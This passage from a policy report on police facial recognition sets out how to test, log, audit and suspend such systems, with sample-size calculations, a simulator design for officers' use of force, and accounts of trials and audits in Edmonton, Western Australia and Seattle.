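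Testers need far fewer passes if they use a long watchlist. By the proportional rule described earlier, a rate of 1 in 14,700 with 7,000 images corresponds to about 1 in 570 with the 180,000 images that the laboratory used. Testers can rule out a rate that high with about 1,700 passes. This works only if the rule holds and the long list contains the same kinds of faces and photographs as the real one.

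### Why repeated walks count for less

Those 1,700 passes should be by 1,700 different people, because ten walks by one volunteer mostly test the same face ten times.

The Corsight test shows the effect. With all seven false alerts at threshold 55 coming from three people, the standard error was 0.13 percentage points. If all 3,988 passes had been independent, it would have been only about 0.07 points. The passes were therefore worth roughly 1,000 independent ones. The general formula is:

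Equivalent independent passes = passes ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of walks per person, and r measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's results) to 1 (always the same). When r is 1, only the number of people matters. In the Corsight test, r was about 0.3.

At threshold 63 the software raised no false alerts, and the laboratory expects a rate below 1 in 20,000 with an 18,000-image list. That is a sensible best estimate, because the rate was already about that low at threshold 60, but it is too optimistic as an upper limit. The 3 ÷ n rule would give an upper limit of about 1 in 13,300 even if every pass had been independent, and about 1 in 3,300 with 1,000 independent passes.

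Testing a limit for each demographic group requires still more volunteers. To show that a group's false alert rate would be below 1 in 10,000 with a 7,000-image list, testers using the 180,000-image list need about 1,170 people from that group and no false alerts. The Corsight test included 60 Black women. Recruiting twenty times as many would be expensive, but several forces could share the recordings and the cost.

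Misses are common enough to measure with far fewer people. Based on the spread of results in the laboratory's test, testing 100 listed volunteers, each walking about ten times, would measure the true positive identification rate to within about 3.5 percentage points.

### Staged encounters

In a staged encounter, officers wear the real device and meet volunteers in the street, some of whom are on a dummy watchlist. Testers can time how long messages take to arrive and see what happens when the officer is walking, the volunteer is wearing a hood or it is dark. They can also cause faults, such as cutting the connection halfway through a search. If the device shows the right message after each of 60 such faults, the 3 ÷ n rule puts its failure rate below 5 percent.

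Such a test can contradict the results from recordings, as it did with the Corsight software in Chelmsford. A force relying on the laboratory's videos would have expected the software to find nearly twice as many listed people as it did.

A force can reasonably require that the share of listed people the device finds drop by no more than ten percentage points between the test on recordings and the test on the street. If it drops further, the force has to find out why before continuing. Averaging the two results would hide the drop.

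Staged encounters are also a good way to rehearse the identity checks described earlier, with volunteers who resemble people on the list. They are a poor test of how officers use force, because an officer who knows she is facing an actor is unlikely to draw a gun, and for safety she shouldn't be carrying one.

### A simulator experiment

None of the experiments on wrong warnings described earlier tested alerts on glasses. A buyer could run one in which each officer responds to two filmed scenes in random order. One shows a man wanted for armed robbery with a gun under his jacket, and the other shows an innocent man who resembles him and has only a phone. An instructor controls how the man on the screen reacts, so the scene can continue past the first few seconds.

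A computer assigns each officer at random to one of four groups. The alert always reads, "Possible face match. Wanted for armed robbery."

| Group | Scene with the innocent man | Scene with the wanted man |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | No device | No device |
| Correct alert | Device shows nothing | Alert |
| False alert | Alert | Device shows nothing |
| Cancelled alert | Alert, withdrawn after ten seconds | Device shows nothing |

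In the scene with the innocent man, comparing the groups shows how much harm a false alert does and whether cancelling the alert undoes that harm. In the scene with the wanted man, comparing officers who get a correct alert with officers who have no device shows the benefit of the alert. Two groups have a device that shows nothing when they meet the wanted man, as would happen if the system missed him. If they react more slowly than officers who have no device, they have taken the lack of an alert as reassurance.

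An officer who has just had a false alert may trust the device less in the next scene, so the testers should also analyse the first scenes separately.

They should record four things:

- **Weapon drawing.** Whether the officer draws, points or fires a gun, and how soon.
- **Wrongful detention.** Whether the officer handcuffs the innocent man, or goes on holding him after he has shown a valid driving licence in another name.
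- **Time to correction.** The seconds between the first clear evidence of a mistake, such as the licence or the cancellation, and the moment when the officer lowers the gun or lets the man go.
- **Differences by race.** Black and white actors play each part with the same script, clothes and movements, and the computer chooses at random which of them an officer sees.

Whoever scores the recordings should not know which message the officer received. Otherwise they may judge the same hand movement reasonable after an alert but reckless without one.

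### How many officers the experiment needs

Suppose that 10 percent of officers without the device use wrongful force on the innocent man, which here includes pointing a gun at him, and that a false alert raises this to 20 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of officers in each group is:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

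The figure 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.20, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 196 officers per group. Four groups of 200 make 800 officers.

| Wrongful force without an alert | With a false alert | Officers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 62% | 30 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

The top row uses the gap that Taylor found when a dispatcher wrongly reported a gun. His experiment had about 50 officers in each comparison, which was enough to detect an effect of that size but probably not a smaller one. Eight hundred officers is a lot for one force, but several forces could take part, as they did in Taylor's study.

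As with the tests for bias, the condition for passing should limit how large the rise in wrongful force could plausibly be, because a statistically insignificant difference is not enough. If the rate of wrongful force is 10 percent in both groups, with 200 officers in each, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The police force could require the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference to be below ten points. A device that makes no difference would pass about nine times in ten, and one that doubles wrongful force would hardly ever pass.

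Ten points is a loose limit for something so serious. Testing against a limit of five points would require about 565 officers per group, and a national buyer should pay for that test.

Detecting differences by race takes even more officers. Suppose a false alert raises wrongful force from 10 to 20 percent against white men and from 10 to 30 percent against Black men. The experiment would need about 430 officers for each combination of message and race, or about 1,730 to compare false alerts with no aid. Each officer could play more scenes, but by the fifth they would know what the experiment was about. Researchers can still run a smaller trial and publish the difference they find with its margin of error, as long as nobody presents a wide margin as proof of equal treatment.

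Officers in a simulator expect trouble and know that nobody can die, so the absolute rates may differ greatly from those on patrol. The force should therefore rely mainly on the differences between groups.

### The Edmonton trial

The silent-mode trial in Edmonton, Canada, is the main public example of testing face matching on body cameras. According to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), up to 50 officers were to wear the Axon cameras from 3 to 31 December 2025. The cameras compared faces with police mugshots of the roughly 7,000 people on the caution and warrant lists.

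Officers did their normal work, and specially trained colleagues were to review the footage later and check each possible match. The police promised to delete the still images after the test but keep the original video under their usual rules.

Whenever a camera was actively recording, the system automatically checked every face within its range of about four metres for a match. Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reports that this was meant to happen only in daylight and only when officers were investigating something or answering a call.

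Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* describes the trial as operator-initiated recognition, but it is better described as live facial recognition that starts when an officer begins recording. The officer did not pick out a face, and the camera scanned the witness and the neighbour at the door along with the suspect.

In December Axon would not say whose software it was using. CBC News later obtained documents showing that it came from Corsight. Edmonton police were therefore testing Corsight's software on the public while Essex Police, which had paused its own deployments, was still investigating it. It is unclear whether both forces had the same version.

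The documents also revealed a "critical fault" that stopped all matching for a week, about a quarter of the planned trial. The police asked for three more weeks in January, but Biometric Update could not establish whether they got them. It is useful to find an outage like this in silent mode, because officers relying on alerts would have received none for a week and, unless the device showed a fault, could have concluded that nobody dangerous was nearby.

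Ben Henderson, who chairs the city's police commission, said the police would report on the trial before taking any further action. His commission had reviewed the project in September 2025 and did not object, because its only purpose was to collect data. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) reports that Alberta's privacy commissioner was still reviewing the project in April 2026, after the dispute over prior approval. A year after the trial began, neither the police report nor a decision by the commissioner appears to have been published.

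The delay weakens the case for having run the trial at all, because members of the public had their faces scanned and so far have seen no results. Barry Friedman, a former chair of Axon's ethics board, told the Associated Press that a pilot was a great idea but that this one lacked transparency and accountability.

### What the Edmonton figures could show

Even a full report might leave the false alert rate uncertain. Suppose each officer worked half of the 22 days that remained after the outage, and each camera scanned 30 different people a shift. If none of those 16,500 passes produced a false alert, the upper limit on the rate would still be about 1 in 5,500, much too high to show that the rate is below 1 in 14,700. Officers who answer calls also meet some of the same people repeatedly, so the real limit would be higher.

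Checking the alerts cannot reveal misses, because the software produces no alert when it misses someone on the watchlist. Body cameras allow a further check that vans do not, because officers usually write down whom they dealt with. Reviewers can take the names from these reports, find those on the watchlist, and count how many set off an alert. This will probably make the system look better than it is, since people who give an officer their name tend to stand in front of the camera for longer than people who walk past. Testing with volunteers on a test list would partly address this. The police announcement mentions neither check.

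Officers' reports would also help reviewers check whether alerts were correct. A trained reviewer comparing two photographs can make the same mistake as the software, as the earlier face-matching experiments showed. If the officer took fingerprints or saw a passport, the reviewer should rely on that evidence instead of the photographs.

The force needs a rule for what to do when a reviewer finds a murder suspect in yesterday's recording. Ignoring the match would be hard to defend, but acting on it turns the test into a police operation. The force could pass on a match only when the warrant is for a serious crime and a second reviewer agrees, and publish how often this happens.

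### Why silent mode cannot measure reactions

Edmonton's police said that after the test they would evaluate the safety benefits and the effect on daily policing. Silent mode provides little evidence about either, because no officer saw an alert and so none could call for help, or draw a gun on the wrong person, in response to one.

Reviewers can measure whether an alert would have come in time by noting the moment of each match and checking the video to see whether the officer already knew who the person was. If most correct alerts come after the officer knew, the system adds little. But reviewers cannot see what the officer would have done with an earlier alert. A reviewer who has just watched a man throw a punch will find it easy to believe that a warning would have helped, and may not consider that an officer who had been warned might have grabbed the man first.

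The matching figures may change once officers start receiving live alerts. An officer who hopes for an alert may turn towards people, stand closer to them or keep the camera recording for longer. The system would then scan more faces from better angles and produce more alerts, both correct and false.

### A limited live trial

In the live trial, officers see alerts and may act on them, following the checking rules and with a reviewer who is away from the encounter. The trial needs a comparison group because officers also find wanted people without the system. The simplest design switches alerts on for randomly chosen shifts and off for the others, with the same officers in both. If officers choose when to switch the alerts on, they will choose busy nights, when they would find more wanted people anyway, and the results will overstate the system's effect.

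Western Australia's police had no such comparison in their trial, which put cameras on and around police vehicles at 43 locations. McConvey (2026), in *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans*, reports that the police saw a "tangible increase in community safety", but nobody can tell how many of the 122 arrests they would have made anyway.

Bot Mutiny reports that all nine false alerts in the same trial led to an interaction with the person flagged, so no human check stopped any of them beforehand. London officers, by contrast, left four of ten wrongly flagged people alone. The Australian police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that none of the nine was arrested and none complained. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because someone the police stop for a few minutes may not know there is anything to complain about.

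A "trial" can also be ordinary police work with new equipment. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’* describes a study of ten London trials between 2016 and 2019, which searched for people the police actually wanted, and 69 trials in South Wales. The researchers found that earlier trials had not covered how the technology would affect the people and organisations around it. A force can avoid this criticism by publishing, before the trial starts, what it will measure and what result would make it stop.

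Suppose officers without alerts find a listed person in one shift out of 20, and alerts double that rate. To detect the difference, the trial would need about 470 shifts with alerts and 470 without, or about 19 shifts for each of 50 officers. Shifts by the same officer resemble one another, so the force should plan for somewhat more than that.

A trial this size provides little evidence about the worst harms. If no officer wrongly points a gun at anyone in 470 live shifts, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 157 shifts. A force with 1,000 officers on duty each day could then have six such incidents a day. The simulator trial therefore has to come first, and one serious incident should stop the live trial. Someone who did not choose the product should have the power to stop the trial.

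### The acceptance table

The College of Policing's limit of 1 in 1,000 for false alerts, which Essex Police calls a "national requirement", is the only number in the table that comes from official police guidance. It is too loose for glasses, since an officer who scans 3,000 faces in a shift would get about three false alerts, so the table adds a stricter limit. Human review of every alert is one of the principles that Smith published for Axon. The other pass marks are judgements, and a force should set its own before it sees any results.

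The face-matching limits are for a small trial with a watchlist of 7,000 images. A force that plans to equip 1,000 officers needs a stricter limit on false alerts, such as the 1 in 150,000 suggested earlier.

| Requirement | Test | Measure | Pass mark | Basis | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The device finds listed people | Recorded video, then staged encounters | TPIR | At least 80%, by day and at night | Judgement | The staged result is over 10 points below the recorded one |
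| It seldom flags anyone else | Recorded video with a long watchlist | Upper 95% limit of FPIR | Below 1 in 1,000 | Published guidance | The system exceeds the limit |
| False alerts stay rare for each officer | The same test | Upper 95% limit of FPIR | Below 1 in 14,700 | Judgement | False alerts exceed the number fixed in advance |
| No group bears far more false alerts | The same test, by group | Upper 95% limit of each group's FPIR | Below 1 in 10,000 | Judgement | Any group's rate is above the limit |
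| The officer can tell when a search fails | Staged faults | Faults followed by the right message | 60 out of 60 | Judgement | The device shows "no match" after a failed search |
| Officers clear innocent people quickly | Staged false alerts | Arrests, and time until release | No arrests in 50, and 45 people free within 5 minutes | Judgement | An officer arrests a volunteer |
| False alerts add little wrongful force | Simulator | Upper 95% limit of the increase over no aid | Below 10 points | Judgement | The increase exceeds 10 points halfway through |
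| Cancelled alerts add little wrongful force | Simulator | The same measure | Below 10 points | Judgement | A cancellation does not appear |
| Most alerts are right | Silent-mode field trial | Alert precision | At least 50% | Judgement | Matching fails for an hour without a warning |
| A person reviews every alert | Live trial logs | Alerts reviewed before officers act | 100% | Axon's published principle | An officer acts on an unreviewed alert |
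| Officers find more listed people | Live trial on random shifts | Lower 95% limit of the increase per shift | Above zero | Judgement | An officer arrests someone, or points a gun at them, because of a false match |

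## Monitoring, correcting and withdrawing a system in use

A test result applies to one version of the software, with one watchlist, used by particular officers. All of these change after approval. To notice when a system has become unfit, a force needs a record of every alert and a way to find events that leave no record.

### What to log for each alert

Suppose an officer wearing smart glasses holds a man outside a station for 22 minutes because the software has matched him with a wanted burglar. He is somebody else. The log might contain these entries:

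| Field | Entry | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Face 84 pixels wide, sharp, nearly front-on | The image was good enough to search |
| Score and threshold | 57, with the threshold at 55 | The software made a weak false match |
| Software version | The version that the force tested | No untested update caused it |
| Watchlist entry and reason | Burglary warrant, which the court confirmed that morning | The watchlist was correct |
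| Exact message, with the time | 18:02, "Likely match", with a name | The display overstated the evidence |
| What the officer did | Opened the photographs for two seconds. Saw a valid driving licence at 18:05. Let the man go at 18:24 | The officer ignored the licence for 19 minutes |
| Outcome | Licensing authority confirmed his identity | The alert was false, not unresolved |

The testers had expected some software errors of this kind, because only about one in ten alerts scoring between 55 and 60 was right in the earlier example. The display then presented a weak alert as a strong one, and the officer held the man long after the evidence had cleared him. A force that knew only that the alert was false might raise the threshold to 60 and do nothing else. That would have prevented this stop, but the same officer would probably ignore the next man's licence too. If the man had been the burglar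 and the court had cancelled the warrant a week earlier, the log would have recorded a correct match and a faulty watchlist.

The device should record most of these entries automatically, and nobody should be able to edit them. The officer should write an account before reading the log, because otherwise the account will match the log even if the log is wrong. Searches that return nothing also need an entry, including repeated scans of the same person.

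The outcome field needs a strict definition. Police in Seattle reported that their camera centre had assisted in 17 homicide cases in 2025 and helped to close ten. Barnett reports in *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle* that auditors found the police counted any action by an analyst as "support", even checking one camera and learning nothing. For each alert, the log should record what the officer did that they would not have done without it.

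### Which changes need a new test

| Change | What can go wrong | Before officers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Both error rates can shift, for some groups more than others | Repeat the recorded-video and bias tests |
| Different match threshold | More false alerts or more misses | Recalculate both rates for every group from the existing recordings |
| Longer watchlist | False alerts rise roughly in proportion | Retest if the list exceeds the length that the force approved |
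| Stale warrants | Officers arrest the right person without legal grounds | Check the court's records every day. No software test will help |
| New camera, or first winter in use | Poorer images | Repeat the staged encounters |
| New users | Less training, or different legal powers | Rehearse false alerts with the new officers |
| New purpose | Nobody has weighed the benefits and harms | Write a new use case and start again |

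Gradual changes are easy to miss. A watchlist that grows by 2 percent a month doubles in three years, and the number of false alerts doubles with it. The software should therefore block the loading of more images than the approved maximum.

Testing an update takes less work than the first test if the force has kept its recordings. Testers can run the old and new versions on the same faces and examine only the passes where the results differ. The contract should forbid the supplier from installing an update without permission and require that the old version stay available in case the new one fails. Updates can also add new functions. Axon has promised Seattle that it will disable new surveillance features by default, according to *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* (Barnett, 2026). A buyer should put such a commitment in the contract.

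### An immigration app for local police

Mobile Fortify began as a tool for federal agents. A version for local police, called Mobile Identify, appeared on Google's app store on 30 October 2025 and had disappeared by 5 December, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP provides facial recognition mobile app for local law enforcement*. 404 Media's *DHS’s Immigrant-Hunting App Removed from Google Play Store* reports that Google said it had not removed the app. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) declined to say how widely police had used it, according to Biometric Update's *CBP Mobile Identify app pulled from Google Play Store amid intensifying scrutiny*.

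Cox later obtained the privacy form for an app called the Task Force Module, which appears to be the same app under a new name. The form lists the app's launch date as 24 September 2025. According to the dates in *ICE's Task Force Model Grew From 522 to 2,067 Agencies* (Ramm, 2026), that was one day before ICE approved the form.

As of 3 December 2026, it is not publicly known whether any local officer has used the app. Ramm found no report of a local scan and no figure for how many agencies have it. Anderson inferred from the launch date that police were probably already using it. That inference is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because a launch date on a form may only be the planned date.

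The pool of possible users has grown. The app is meant for local officers whom ICE has authorised to enforce immigration law, and those who do this outside jails belong to ICE's Task Force Model. That programme had 522 agencies when ICE approved the form and 2,067 on 1 December 2026. Because the form covers a category of user rather than a list of agencies, the number of agencies could almost quadruple without anyone having to approve the app again.

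The new users also differ from the old ones. The National Immigration Forum, an advocacy group quoted in Biometric Update's *CBP expands mobile facial recognition to local police through new app*, says the programme is expanding with less training and oversight than before. A sheriff's deputy may use the app during ordinary police work, and Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project told Anderson it was unclear whether the deputy needs any suspicion before scanning someone. Some of the reference photographs are also being used for a new purpose, since they come from a system built to check travellers at the border.

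A contract can prevent this kind of spread by naming each agency and the number of devices it may use. Any additional agency would then need its own use case, and its officers would have to pass the rehearsals.

### Finding what the statistics miss

Misses leave no record, so a force has to keep testing with volunteers after launch, using the kind of test list the College of Policing calls a Blue Watchlist. Every month, 100 volunteers could each walk past an officer on patrol once and note the time.

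If the system still finds 85 percent of listed people, under 1 percent of tests will produce alerts for fewer than 75 of the volunteers. If the rate has fallen to 65 percent, about 98 percent of tests will. A result below 75 is therefore good evidence that something has changed. The test alerts should go to the log and not to the officer, who might otherwise stop a volunteer as a suspect.

Stops that end without an arrest are also easy to miss, because a count of arrests leaves them out. Ramm retells one man's account of such a stop. The 23-year-old American citizen said that federal agents stopped him on his way home from a gym in Chicago, handcuffed him in their car and photographed his face, and that one of them then remarked that he had papers.

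An independent reviewer should look for such stops by drawing a random sample of body-camera recordings from encounters with no arrest and comparing each one with the log and the officer's report. If 5 percent of those encounters include a stop that nobody recorded, a sample of 60 will contain at least one about 95 percent of the time. A sample of 300 would measure the share to within about 2.5 percentage points. An officer can defeat this check by switching the camera off, so the reviewer should also look for logged searches that have no matching video and count each as a failure.

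### What courts and defendants need to know

Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail after a false face match. She might have stayed free if a detective had told a judge where her name came from. According to the ACLU of Maryland, a bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator then passed the name to a detective in Montgomery County as a software match.

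In his application for an arrest warrant, the detective wrote that Williams had been "identified" and that he had confirmed the identification by comparing photographs. According to the ACLU, which represents her, he did not mention that the identification was based entirely on the face search. Nobody involved knew who had run the search or with what software. A judge reading the application would have thought that a person had recognised Williams and a detective had checked the identification.

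The ACLU wants police to stop relying on face searches run by outsiders. This is sensible, because a force can't disclose the score, the threshold or the other candidates if it never had them.

American law already gives defendants some protection. In Brady v. Maryland (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the accused. In a face search, that could include a low match score or a second candidate. In State v. Arteaga (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defendant details of a face search, including the software's error rates. But a defendant who doesn't know that a search took place can't ask for its details.

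A live alert is even easier to conceal, because an officer can write that he recognised the man from a briefing. A suitable requirement might read, "Every arrest report and warrant application that follows an alert or face search says so, and the log entry goes to the prosecutor within 48 hours," though the time limit is a placeholder. An auditor can test the rule by listing every arrest made within an hour of an alert on the same officer's device and checking whether the report mentions the alert. A log entry contains no source code, and if suppliers object that disclosure reveals trade secrets, a judge can limit who sees anything more sensitive.

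### Notice and redress

People can't complain about an alert they don't know about. The privacy form for the local immigration app states that people receive no notice when an officer photographs them. According to the *Mobile Fortify* advisory, the federal version does not let people decline to be photographed, and DHS stores the location of each scan with the picture.

An officer who stops someone because of an alert should give them a card with the log number, the reason for the stop and the address of a complaints body outside the force. The person can use the number to obtain their log entry without another face scan to prove their identity. The force should answer within 20 working days and correct whatever caused the alert. If the stop was wrongful, the force should also apologise and offer compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Williams was still asking three Maryland police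 departments for an apology in April 2026, almost five years after her arrest.

Officers may need to delay giving the card when it would warn a dangerous suspect, but they should record why. A force can't notify each passer-by its cameras scan unless it identifies them, so it has to rely on signs and published figures.

### The Seattle audit

On 9 November 2026 the Policing Project published an audit of Seattle's Real Time Crime Center, where police staff use an Axon system to watch cameras and direct officers in the field. The police are not allowed to use facial recognition, but the system can search video for objects and clothing. Barnett reports that in one police test, a search for someone in grey trousers and a grey shirt returned a pigeon.

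The audit of Seattle's Real-Time Crime Center makes 19 recommendations (KIRO 7, *Audit identifies gaps in safeguards for Seattle’s Real-Time Crime Center*, 2026). It found that some protections rest on informal procedures instead of written rules (Gaitán, *Audit Recommends New Guardrails for Seattle Police Surveillance Tools*, 2026). It also called for fixes to AI searches that nobody logs (FOX 13 Seattle, *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video*, 2026). Both faults would be serious in an officer-facing system, because an auditor can't test an unwritten rule or review an unlogged search.

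The city's own inspectors had already found that practice no longer matched what the council had approved. Sundberg (2026) reports in *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities* that traffic cameras were streaming to the centre without authorisation and that federal agencies had access to traffic camera data. The police had over 1,300 cameras connected or registered, more than the public had been told (KIRO 7's *New report finds Seattle police camera network larger than previously reported* (2026)). Finding such discrepancies requires inspecting the equipment as well as reading the policies.

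The audit did not examine cybersecurity or number plate readers, which the city had switched off to comply with a new state law (Sundberg, *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle* (2026)). The auditors' independence is also open to question. Seattle's police chief sat on the Policing Project's board until March 2026, the month the mayor commissioned the audit (PubliCola, *What Is the NYU Policing Project* (2026)). The project's founder, Barry Friedman, was once a member of Axon's ethics board. Neither fact shows that the findings were lenient, and the auditors did call the evidence that such surveillance solves or prevents crime "thin".

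Mayor Katie Wilson announced an expansion the day after the audit appeared. She promised access logs and regular internal audits, but left out the most demanding recommendation, that police get a warrant before tracing someone's past movements. A study of whether the system works is not due until early 2027. The police also agreed to finish a public dashboard they had promised in 2024. *Police Surveillance Dashboard Lacks Detail* (Barnett, 2026) was already criticising the dashboard in December.

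An auditor of an officer-facing system should have the right to choose alerts at random, test devices without warning and publish findings without police approval. The force should not expand the system until it has answered every finding in writing.

### How long to keep the records

A detailed log is itself a surveillance record, since it shows where innocent people were and contains pictures of their faces. Written rules can't fully protect it, because, as the Seattle auditors warned, outsiders could obtain footage with a subpoena or a records request. The surest protection is to delete what the force doesn't need.

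Logging only alerts avoids keeping a record of most scanned faces. If 1,000 officers each scan 3,000 faces in a shift, a full log would add three million face records a day, while the scans would produce about 200 false alerts at the error rate given earlier. But nobody can later search the deleted faces for missed matches, which is why the monthly test uses volunteers.

| Person | Face image | Rest of the log |
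|---|---|---|
| Passer-by who sets off no alert | Delete within one second | Keep hourly totals only |
| Person an officer scans without a match | Delete after 31 days | Keep for three years, without a name |
| Person wrongly flagged | Delete after 31 days, unless they ask the force to keep it | Keep for three years, without a name |
| Person arrested after an alert | Keep until the case and any appeal end | The same |

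These periods are proposals. Deleting the photograph right after a failed search would protect privacy better, but it would destroy any evidence that an officer had scanned someone without good reason. A month gives the person time to complain and the reviewer time to draw a sample. The local immigration app keeps every photograph for 15 years, as Mobile Fortify does. If an officer scanned a 15-year-old by mistake, the photograph would stay in the system until that person was 30.

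### When to suspend or withdraw the system

Essex Police paused its cameras after three false alerts in nine days, but a force should set its limits in advance, before anyone has a reason to excuse bad results. The figures below are placeholders for a force with 50 officers using glasses, each working five shifts a week.

| Trigger | What stops | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| One arrest, or one gun pointed at someone, because of a false match | All identity alerts | Any supervisor on duty, or the outside inspector |
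| 70 false identity alerts in a week | All identity alerts | The control room, automatically |
| Fewer than 75 of 100 volunteers found, twice running | Continuous scanning | The officer in charge of testing |
| One "no match" message after a failed search | All searches on that software version | Any supervisor on duty |
| One cancelled weapon alert that fails to reach a device | All weapon alerts | The control room |
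| One search for an unapproved purpose or agency | That user's access, and the whole agency's after a second | The outside inspector |

The second limit follows from the earlier rule of no more than one false alert per officer in five shifts, which allows 50 a week. Even if the true rate were 50 a week, chance would produce 70 or more in fewer than one week in 200. If the rate doubled to 100, the force would reach 70 almost every week.

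A suspension could let a dangerous person walk past officers, and police may object to it for that reason. To limit this risk, each trigger stops only the affected function, and officers can still work from photographs and radio messages. A mistaken suspension means a few days without alerts, which is less serious than the wrongful detention that a continuing fault may cause.

Restarting the system should be harder than stopping it. If a fault has led to an arrest or a drawn gun, only the outside inspector should be able to switch the alerts back on, because a chief who has publicly defended the purchase has a motive to call every fault isolated. The inspector should first see a written explanation of the cause and proof that the system has passed a retest. Approval should also lapse after a year unless the force shows that the benefit has continued.

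Seattle's mayor has promised to shut down the cameras for at least 60 days if the city receives a demand from law enforcement that it can't legally refuse. The promise sets a clear trigger and a minimum length, but no condition for restarting the cameras. Shutting them down also doesn't protect footage the city already holds.

Removing an app from a store, as happened with Mobile Identify, is not enough to withdraw it permanently, because copies may remain on officers' phones. The supplier also has to make its servers reject every request, and the force has to erase the watchlists from each device and inspect the devices to confirm this. The force should keep the logs that open cases depend on, and prosecutors should notify every defendant whose arrest began with an alert from the faulty version.
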